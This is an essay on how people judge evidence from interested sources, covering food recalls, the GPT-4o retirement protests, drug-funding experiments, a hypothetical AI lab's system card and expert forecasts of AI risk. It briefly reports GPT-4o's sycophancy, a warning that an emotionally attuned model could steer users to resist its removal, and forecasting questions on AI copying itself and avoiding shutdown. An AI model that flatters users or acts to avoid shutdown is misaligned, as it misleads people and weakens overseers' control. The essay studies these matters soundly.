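People who say in an experiment that they would stop buying a product may buy it anyway, so some researchers have used shopping records. In June 1996, Kraft Foods recalled two Australian peanut butters, Kraft and Eta, after investigators linked them to more than 100 cases of salmonella poisoning. Both were off the shelves for almost five months, and their main competitor's market share rose from 15 to 70 per cent. Shopping records from 615 households in Melbourne and Sydney show how the two brands recovered.

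| | Kraft | Eta |
|---|---|---|
| Market share before the recall | 42% | 13% |
| Households that bought the brand after the recall, by the end of 2000 | 49% | 20% |
| Median time until those households bought it | 196 days | 341 days |
| Sales within a quarter of its return, compared with before | 70% | Less than half |

Loyalty seems to have helped Kraft, though the table alone does not show this, because Kraft had more customers before the recall and advertised heavily afterwards. Households that had bought mostly Kraft or mostly Eta before the recall tended to return to that brand sooner, even after allowing for advertising and for how much peanut butter they ate. If Kraft's customers had been half as loyal, they would initially have returned at a rate about 25 per cent lower. The advantage from loyalty had shrunk by more than 15 per cent by the end of the five months.

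Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007) found that the crisis also reduced Kraft's ordinary sales, made its marketing less effective and left it more vulnerable to competitors' marketing.

A larger study seems to contradict the finding on loyalty. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2012) examined 60 grocery recalls in Britain and the Netherlands between 2000 and 2007, including chocolate with salmonella and baby food containing glass. For each household, they compared the affected brand's share of purchases in the year before the recall with its share in the year after. The share fell most among the households that had been most loyal, a pattern they compared to "love becomes hate".

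Arithmetic may explain part of that result. Suppose one household buys a brand for 80 per cent of its chocolate and another for 20 per cent, and both cut their purchases of it by a quarter. The loyal household's share falls by 20 percentage points and the other's by 5, because the loyal household bought more of the brand to begin with, not because it feels more betrayed. The two studies also measured different things, since a household can be among the first to buy Kraft again and still buy less of it than it used to.

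Companies that accepted blame did not lose significantly more market share, according to Cleeren and colleagues, but their advertising became less effective and their customers more sensitive to price. Other brands appear to have benefited, since households bought more of that type of product overall when one company accepted blame. However, the companies that accepted blame had often caused the problem. Cadbury said that its own production had contaminated its chocolate, while Bacardi blamed a packaging supplier for its bursting bottles. Researchers therefore cannot use the shopping records to separate the effect of accepting blame from the effect of being at fault. Research on companies that disclose their own faults has the same problem.

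Purchases are an imperfect measure of trust. A family may buy Kraft again because they like the taste, and a business may keep using an AI model it distrusts because switching would mean rewriting its software.

### The GPT-4o protests

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering and agreeable, a fault known as *sycophancy*. On 7 August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored access within days. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

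Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it, for example in their work, with some overlap between the two groups. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the campaign's most vocal members rather than ChatGPT's users as a whole. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions in Japanese and English. One user described losing a "friend of my heart", and another complained that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

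Lai and Wu set out to explain the protest, not to test whether attached users believed that GPT-4o flattered them. Posts with a campaign hashtag would be a poor test of that, because users who gave up the model because of the evidence had little reason to write one.

The posts show how people could defend GPT-4o without disputing the evidence. Lai quotes one user who wrote, "The Human-AI connection is not a bug." Another did not care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". Someone who thinks this way could accept that GPT-4o scores high on sycophancy and still prefer it. Some of the warmth they value may be what an evaluator counts as excessive agreement.

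Attached users also had some fair arguments for discounting the evidence. OpenAI had withdrawn the worst update months before the protest began, and Anthropic's 2025 tests of its own and OpenAI's models had shown sycophancy in other models too. A user could reasonably conclude that sycophancy was a poor reason to single out GPT-4o. But users' good experiences were weak evidence that the model was safe, since flattery can feel like support.

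The protest also shows that people can be attached to a model without being loyal to its maker. A shopper who likes Kraft peanut butter usually has no complaint against Kraft, but these users defended GPT-4o against the company that built it. One asked others not to hate GPT-5, because "it's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". Another told chief executive Sam Altman that removing GPT-4o was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". They admired the model and were critical of the company, which gave them two reasons to doubt what OpenAI said against GPT-4o.

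OpenAI gave them further reasons for distrust. Wu notes that the company had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. This safety evidence came from a company that wanted people to accept the replacement. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In November, an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote that he hoped "it dies soon". If Kim's results on insulting political articles apply here, that post may have made users less willing to consider its criticism.

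The anger resembled the betrayal that Grégoire and Fisher described, in that strongly attached users considered a decision unfair. Lai found language about rights and consent in 52 per cent of posts that described the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced", compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. The first group had only 31 posts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Few people wrote about moving to another company's chatbot. Lai suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's service, so they could get it back only by protesting.

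Some people considered the attachment itself a danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people until they actively oppose its removal. The paper itself interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capabilities. That interpretation fits many of the posts Lai collected, but not those from people who had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without notice. The protest alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because users would also defend a model that had simply been useful.

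## Experiments on who reports the evidence and what they stand to gain

OpenAI's criticism of GPT-4o served its commercial interests. To measure how much such interests affect people's judgments of evidence, researchers have shown people similar evidence and changed who paid for it or presented it. Most of these experiments concern medicine, food or politics. One used an AI chatbot as the source, but the chatbot discussed economics rather than its own safety.

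### Company funding and doctors' confidence

In drug trials, as in system cards, the company selling the product often pays for the tests. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how doctors respond to this. They invented three drugs, for diabetes, high cholesterol and angina, and wrote summaries of trials in which each drug worked. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as sample size and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. Some summaries named no funder, and some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Others named a large drug company and said that the lead researcher had financial ties to it.

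The researchers invited 503 internists (specialists in adult medicine), and 269 took part. Each read three summaries that together covered every level of rigour and every kind of funding statement.

The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials, but they also rated trials lower if a drug company had funded them. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* reports that, compared with naming no funder, naming a drug company multiplied the odds that a doctor would consider the trial highly rigorous by 0.63, the odds of confidence in its results by 0.71 and the odds of willingness to prescribe by 0.68. If half the doctors would have prescribed a drug without a funding statement, an odds ratio of 0.68 would reduce that share to about 40 per cent. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug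 after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

Company funding lowered doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug by 32 per cent, almost as much as the 36 per cent drop when a trial's rigour was low rather than medium, according to MDedge's *Just say no industry sponsored studies*. The effect of funding was similar for rigorous and weak trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend more on its methods than on its funding.

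Doctors may still have had good reason to discount the rigorous trials. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that readers cannot easily tell whether a company has withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. A trial's good methods do not solve any of these problems. But known cases of misconduct don't show how much more common it is in company research, so nobody can say exactly how large the discount should be. Readers of a system card have the same difficulty deciding how much to discount an AI developer's evidence.

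Two later experiments found no clear penalty. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used summaries of 75 real company-funded trials. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one summary, which left out the funding, named the company, or named both the company and the trial researchers' ties to it. Average confidence in the conclusions differed between versions by at most 0.6 points on a 10-point scale, and no difference was statistically significant. However, the experimenters designed the study to detect only a large effect, so they could have missed a moderate one.

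In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked nearly 400 Dutch psychiatrists to judge a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. The average credibility rating was 4.6 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.8 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet they strongly agreed (8 out of 10 on average) that a drug company can influence study results. They were suspicious of company research in general but didn't apply that suspicion to this trial. Psychiatrists who had recently met a drug company representative rated the trial about 0.6 points more credible, although this correlation does not show that the meetings changed their judgement.

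Differences in design may explain why only the American doctors reacted to the funding. They could compare three funding statements, while the French and Dutch doctors each read only one summary. The Americans may also have known what the researchers were looking for. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the doctors knew the study was about funding disclosure, but Science-Based Medicine describes an invitation that mentioned only prescribing decisions. The French and Dutch researchers hid their aims. People may therefore think little about who funded a study unless something draws their attention to it, such as a comparison with an independent study.

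### Whether partners make company research more credible

A company can try to reassure people by working with outsiders. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on how people judge research partnerships. In the first, 526 Americans were told about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the 15 possible combinations of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Participants rated how fairly the partnership would behave, for instance whether it would hide important findings. A second experiment asked 627 people about research into the benefits of genetically modified grain.

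| Partners | Fairness out of 7, trans fats | Fairness out of 7, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Kellogg's with all three others | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| The three others without Kellogg's | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Each combination had only 26 to 50 participants, so the averages across combinations are more reliable than any single row. Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.9 points in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second. Including the campaign group raised it by 0.4 and 0.3 points, which made up for less than half the loss. Neither the university nor the government agency made a reliable difference to fairness. People who considered a partnership unfair were less willing to change their diet because of its results or to share them.

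In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views in their own words. Of those asked about a partnership that included Kellogg's, 69 per cent called the company a problem, and 30 per cent thought the other partners might keep it in check. One participant said the presence of a food company brought to mind "the tobacco industry and all that corruption".

Participants judged a plan, so the experiments cannot show whether they would have believed the results. Besley and colleagues also did not test other safeguards, such as independent advisory boards or greater transparency. Those might work better than adding partners, since people can't tell from a partner's name who controls the data or who can stop publication.

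### Statements against interest

A *statement against interest* is a claim that appears to go against the interests of the person or company that makes it. In 1966, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed that such a claim can make even a disreputable speaker persuasive. Their speaker, a criminal, was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*.

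*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken worked out a mechanism. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could clean up quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk permanent damage to the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the environment.

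Some participants learned that the lawyer had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The speech persuaded the first group less. They thought he was sincere, but that his background had given him a one-sided view of the facts, which the researchers called a *knowledge bias*. Other participants learned who was in the audience. When the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants suspected him of hiding his real opinion, which the researchers called a *reporting bias*. He was more persuasive when he said the same thing to the company's workers.

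This happens because people ask themselves why a speaker has taken a position. If the speaker's background or audience is enough to explain it, people have less reason to think the speaker took it because of the facts. If the position goes against both, the facts become the most likely explanation.

The same reasoning could apply to staff at Northgate. An engineer who spent years building its safeguards may sincerely overrate them, while a sales manager who praises them to customers may not believe the praise. If the sales manager instead tells customers that the safeguards are weak, neither bias explains the claim, so listeners have more reason to believe it. But this holds only if listeners agree about what the speaker stands to gain, and a critic may see a lab's warnings as advertising.

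Wood listed several experiments in which speakers who defied expectations seemed more honest and changed more minds, but also some that found a weaker effect or none. In one of those, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker the audience knew nothing about. Wood noted that few researchers had checked what their audiences expected. She also predicted that the effect would disappear if a speaker's position was too far from the listener's own, because the listener would refuse to believe that facts could support it. Someone who considers talk of human extinction absurd might therefore look for a hidden motive behind a lab's warning, even if the warning clearly cost the lab money.

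The Dutch experiment also tests this idea. Half the psychiatrists read that the new drug worked no better than an existing one and had worse side effects. This version scored 0.8 points higher for credibility than the favourable one. The difference was no larger when a drug company had paid for the trial, so the psychiatrists probably didn't treat the unfavourable result as a statement against interest. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists knew journals publish too many favourable results, which would make them wary of good news from anyone.

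### Disclosing a fault before someone else does

Lawyers sometimes reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side can, a tactic called *stealing thunder*. In 1993, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested it with mock jurors in a criminal and a civil trial. The information did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first than when only the opponent revealed it. Jurors found the side that revealed it more credible, which appeared to explain the effect on verdicts.

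Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found a similar benefit for companies. People rated an organisation as more credible when it announced its own crisis than when they heard about it from someone else, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis was less serious. This could help the public, since a company that finds and reports its own faults may well be safer than one that waits for journalists to do so, but it could also mislead them, because reporting a fault early doesn't make it any less serious.

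The tactic can fail if people recognise it. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) repeated the courtroom experiment but had the opposing lawyer tell jurors that the other side had revealed the information to soften its impact, and the advantage disappeared. A critic of an AI lab could do the same. When Northgate publishes the 9 per cent leak rate in its system card, the critic can say that the lab knew an outside evaluator was about to find it. Readers who accept this have no reason to consider Northgate especially honest, although they still have no reason to doubt the figure.

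These experiments also compare a company that discloses a fault with one whose fault comes out anyway, so they don't show that disclosure protects a company's reputation better than successfully hiding the fault. A lab has most reason to disclose a fault when it expects others to find it, so outside testing may encourage disclosure as well as uncover hidden faults.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

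In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and to rate how strongly each of 45 events would affect their trust in the people running it. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, generally had a much stronger effect than good news, such as a year without reported problems. The only good news that had a strong effect was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

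This *trust asymmetry* can be reasonable, because a cover-up is stronger evidence that managers are careless than a year without accidents is that they are careful. Slovic's list may have exaggerated the asymmetry, since much of the bad news described specific incidents, while some of the good news described general policies. The students were also predicting their reactions to imaginary events, which people may not do accurately.

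Later researchers found that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002) found that people who already trusted the nuclear industry took both good and bad news about it more favourably than people who distrusted it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) studied attitudes to genetically modified food in Britain. Bad news again affected trust more than good news overall, but the difference was smaller among people who supported the technology than among those who opposed it. Many people in Britain were sceptical of modified food at the time, so part of the average asymmetry may have come from bad news confirming what they already believed.

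If this applies to AI, one incident should damage trust in a lab most among people who were already suspicious of it. Its admirers may take the incident more calmly, though the research on betrayed customers suggests that their patience has limits. Years without an incident may do little to win over critics, who can say that the lab has been lucky or has hidden its failures. Giving outsiders the power to stop a release might do more. But the students who responded so well to Slovic's advisory board were judging local citizens with legal authority, and they might respond differently to evaluators who depend on a lab for access.

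### Distrust of a chatbot

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people have a reason to distrust an AI system. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. Each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after three rounds of conversation.

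The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups before the conversation. One read nothing about bias. Another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the side they opposed, so Republicans read about a liberal bias and Democrats about a conservative one. The last group read the same warning as the third, plus facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party. Altman had donated to politicians in both parties, so the information and photographs shown to each side were real.

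| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.20 points |
| Biased against their party | 0.93 points |
| Biased against their party, plus facts about Altman | 0.86 points |

The strongest warning made ChatGPT 28 per cent less persuasive (margin of error 16 to 40 per cent) and cut the share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief from 34 to 22 per cent. The general warning about bias made no noticeable difference. People seem to have discounted ChatGPT's arguments because they thought it was against their side rather than because they thought it was imperfect.

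The warning about training data had already reduced persuasion by 23 per cent, and the information about Altman had little extra effect. Once participants had heard that the model was biased against them, learning that the chief executive was politically hostile may have told them little new. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore who runs an AI company.

Participants who read the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued more, rather than paying less attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits honest suspicion. The effect was not clearly stronger among committed partisans or people who especially distrusted the other party, although they should have had the strongest motive to resist. Another language model rated how argumentative participants were in the transcripts, so that measure depends on the model's accuracy.

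The warning also made people slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to let one challenge their opinions again. Distrust made ChatGPT's arguments less persuasive, but they still changed many minds after the strongest warning. In Kim's experiments on health care, hostile settings also weakened the effect of arguments without eliminating it.

The experiment measured beliefs immediately after one short conversation with one model, and the effect of distrust may fade over time. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people at first discounted material from an untrustworthy source but later tended to separate the content from its source. A reader who dismisses a lab's claim today could therefore find it more plausible in a month, after forgetting that it came from the lab.

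### System cards, paid evaluations and independent tests

None of these experiments asked people to judge safety evidence about an AI developer, so applying their results to AI labs is an inference. The source of a claim probably matters most to readers who have no settled view of a model's safety, since they have little else to judge the claim by.

Suppose Northgate reports in its system card that its newest model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The lab chose the test, ran it and decided to publish the result. If readers respond as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did, distrustful ones will discount this figure even if the method is excellent, and describing the method in more detail won't help much. They may find the leak rate in the same document easier to believe, because it makes Northgate look worse. The lab would gain less credit for honesty if every rival published similar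 faults, or if readers suspected it of admitting to leaks to distract from something more serious.

Northgate could also pay an outside company to test the model. The experiments with Kellogg's suggest that this would repair only part of the damage, and that the choice of evaluator would matter. A campaign group did more for the partnership's reputation than a university or a government agency did, perhaps because people expected it to stand up to a food company. A lab might therefore gain more credibility by hiring one of its known critics than by hiring a firm that regularly works with the industry. Announcing the arrangement early would also help. Besley and colleagues note that people may discount results they disagree with if they hear them before learning how the research works. Northgate could publish the contract before testing began, showing who chose the tests and whether the lab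 could block the report.

An evaluation that Northgate neither paid for nor controlled should be the most convincing, especially if the evaluator could publish without permission. But an evaluator independent of Northgate may still have interests of its own. It may take money from a rival, or belong to a government that wants its own country's companies to succeed, as CAISI does. Northgate's admirers could then reasonably question the results. The chatbot experiment suggests that Northgate could also get its admirers to discount an accurate evaluation by persuading them that the evaluator was against them.

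## How experts with opposed views weigh the same findings

Experts can check a study's method themselves, so their opinion of whoever ran it should matter less to them than it does to other people. The American doctors who rated company-funded trials lower still recognised which trials were rigorous. But experts have also often spent years defending a position. The experiments on how experts judge unwelcome results come from psychology, medicine and other sciences, and the studies of AI experts cover the risk from AI in general, not particular companies.

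### Reviewers who saw the same method with different results

Journals ask other researchers, called referees, to judge a paper before publication. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent an invented paper to 75 referees of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists used rewards to encourage good conduct, while their critics argued that rewards could spoil a child's natural interest in a task. The paper described an experiment in which preschool children earned toys for solving puzzles. The rewards then stopped, and the experimenters later checked how much the children still played with the puzzles.

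All the referees read the same introduction and method. One group saw results that favoured rewards. For another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the graph so that the results counted against rewards. A third group saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous results, each with the opposite interpretation from the other. Mahoney received 67 reviews.

| Average rating out of 6 | Favourable results | Unfavourable results | No results |
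|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Referees who saw no results were as willing to publish the paper as those who saw favourable ones, so most of the gap in recommendations seems to come from referees marking down unwelcome findings. Referees were least willing to publish ambiguous results, whichever interpretation the paper gave.

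Both versions of the paper also contained the same accidental mistake, a statement that the experimenters had divided eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw favourable results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unfavourable results. Suspicion made the second group better at their job, but the favourable version needed the same scrutiny.

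The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The difference in method ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.8 points. Mahoney also inferred the referees' views from the journal they worked for instead of asking them. The referees hardly agreed with one another about the method. Their ratings scored 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although they had predicted 0.69.

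Referees may also simply like positive findings. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals read a trial that either found a difference between treatments or found none. They were more likely to recommend the positive version, rated its method higher and noticed fewer errors in it. This preference doesn't explain Mahoney's result well, because both of his main versions reported a clear effect, in opposite directions. The preference may also be weaker than it once seemed. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* reports on a later psychology experiment that found only a modest preference, whereas earlier experiments had generally found larger effects.

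### When marking down a contrary study is reasonable

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports an experiment with 297 advanced science students, followed by a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. Among the students, the difference was larger for those with strong beliefs.

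Koehler argued that it is partly legitimate for scientists to judge a study by whether it agrees with their beliefs. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a theory is true, and that half of all studies have a hidden flaw. A sound study always gets the right answer, while a flawed one is equally likely to support or contradict the theory. A new study that supports the theory then has only a 17 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 64 per cent for one that contradicts it. For a scientist who starts at 40 per cent, the figures are 44 and 55 per cent. Weaker beliefs therefore justify a smaller gap, which is the pattern Koehler found among the students.

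By the same calculation, the supportive study should still raise the scientist's belief in the theory from 10 to 25 per cent, even though the study is probably flawed. Three independent studies like it should raise that belief to 75 per cent. The argument therefore does not justify calling each study flawed and staying at 10 per cent. It also does not apply to flaws that anyone can see on the page, such as a report of eight children divided into three equal groups.

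Researchers face a similar problem with their own work. In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) asked whether a result that refutes its author's theory should carry the same weight as one that supports it. The refuting result should carry more weight if readers treat it as a statement against the author's interest.

### Two months of argument about AI risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, generalists with an exceptional record of predicting events a year or two ahead. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, changed neither side's views much. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median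 superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Some readers attributed the lack of change to the debate itself, suspecting that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments.

The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show they can state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their own. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the earlier tournament and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

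Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while concerned participants spent 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that AI could transform the world this century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Everyone debated in an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the opposing group.

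The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation) rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. There was no comparison group that skipped the debate, so it is impossible to say how much the arguments themselves contributed.

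Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. However, some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without having taken it seriously.

### The questions that would change their minds

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. For a good crux, either answer must be realistically possible. In one of the report's examples, Alice gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does this, her estimate rises to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to about 16. This question would rank among the concerned group's better cruxes, yet its answer would give her only about 2 per cent of the information she would gain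 from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

The organisers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for longer ones. The table gives median answers to some of them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does / doesn't | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
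| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The best question for bringing the two sides together was what the evaluators would find, but on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured by several more years without such a demonstration.

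A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will ever raise it to 1 per cent, for the same reason that Northgate's critic could not expect to think worse of the lab on average.

Both groups would have learned a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information, though social pressure could also explain their answers. Relying on peers is reasonable if those peers reach their views independently.

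The groups were closer on longer-term questions. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform humans at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group took as its starting point the extinction of many species after humans arrived.

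The definition of catastrophe may also have exaggerated the dispute. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

### What later results add

These forecasts date from 2023, and most of the questions remain open until 2030, but some short-term predictions from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found both sides had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

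A sceptic could admit to having underestimated the pace of AI progress and still, without contradiction, think extinction very unlikely. In 2023, the sceptics said that AI solving new mathematical problems would barely change their estimate of the risk. But forecasters who have underestimated AI progress once have some reason to doubt their other assumptions about how slowly the world changes.

Later projects have tried to improve the questions. The 2023 participants never said how they would react if several surprising things happened together. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts instead arranged questions about AI risk into linked networks. A survey's answer options can still hide disagreement. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a post about a later expert survey, objects that respondents had to choose between slow, moderate and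 rapid progress by 2030, with no "none of these" option. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have had to choose "slow".

### Why AI researchers disagree

Some AI researchers may dismiss the danger because they don't know the arguments for it. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21 per cent of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.

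Field's correlation could arise because reading about safety makes people worried, or because worried people have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in the institute's project knew the arguments well by the end and remained sceptical. Comparing researchers by employer would raise the same difficulty, because people who think AI is dangerous may choose different jobs from people who don't.

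*Why They Disagree* analyses debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It separates the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitions, facts, beliefs about cause and effect, and moral values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but these categories are also useful for analysing an argument about a lab. For example, a new test result can settle a dispute about how often a model leaks data, but not one about how much risk is acceptable.

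### The safety field's doubts about itself

Some people who work on AI alignment argue that their field is especially prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour what one already believes. They have little direct evidence about future systems, so they rely on long chains of judgment. Bias can affect what they read, how they assess and remember it, how they frame the problem and which experts they trust. A 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found that, among people in general, the odds of choosing material that supported their views were about 1.9 times the odds of choosing material that challenged them.

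Small biases could compound. If each of five stages tilted a conclusion by 10 per cent and the effects multiplied, the total tilt would be about 61 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the stages may overlap and a later one may correct an earlier one. Motives can also bias researchers in either direction, since a researcher may want to believe in a bright future or may take pride in facing a danger that others ignore.

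One reply is that the field knows about these biases and tries to counter them by stating an opponent's case in its strongest form before answering it, and by seriously developing several conflicting views of the problem, including those that seem wrong. Knowing about a bias does not remove it, though. The charge of bias also applies equally to people who dismiss the danger, so it gives no reason to prefer their conclusions.

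### Agreeing on the test first

Mahoney suggested that referees should judge a paper's question and method before seeing its results. This would stop them from marking down a method because they disliked the results. But his referees barely agreed about the method, so the change would make reviews fairer without making them much more consistent.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and must agree on their terms. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as a way to settle disputes that ordinary research leaves unresolved. In Bowes and colleagues' *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), researchers with rival theories about politics and rigid thinking agreed to measure rigidity by how little people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. They then tested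 three hypotheses on 6,181 Americans.

Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration seldom report switching sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said neither had, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some of the last group had learned when each side's theory worked. These scholars had all agreed to work with an opponent, so they were probably more open-minded than most.

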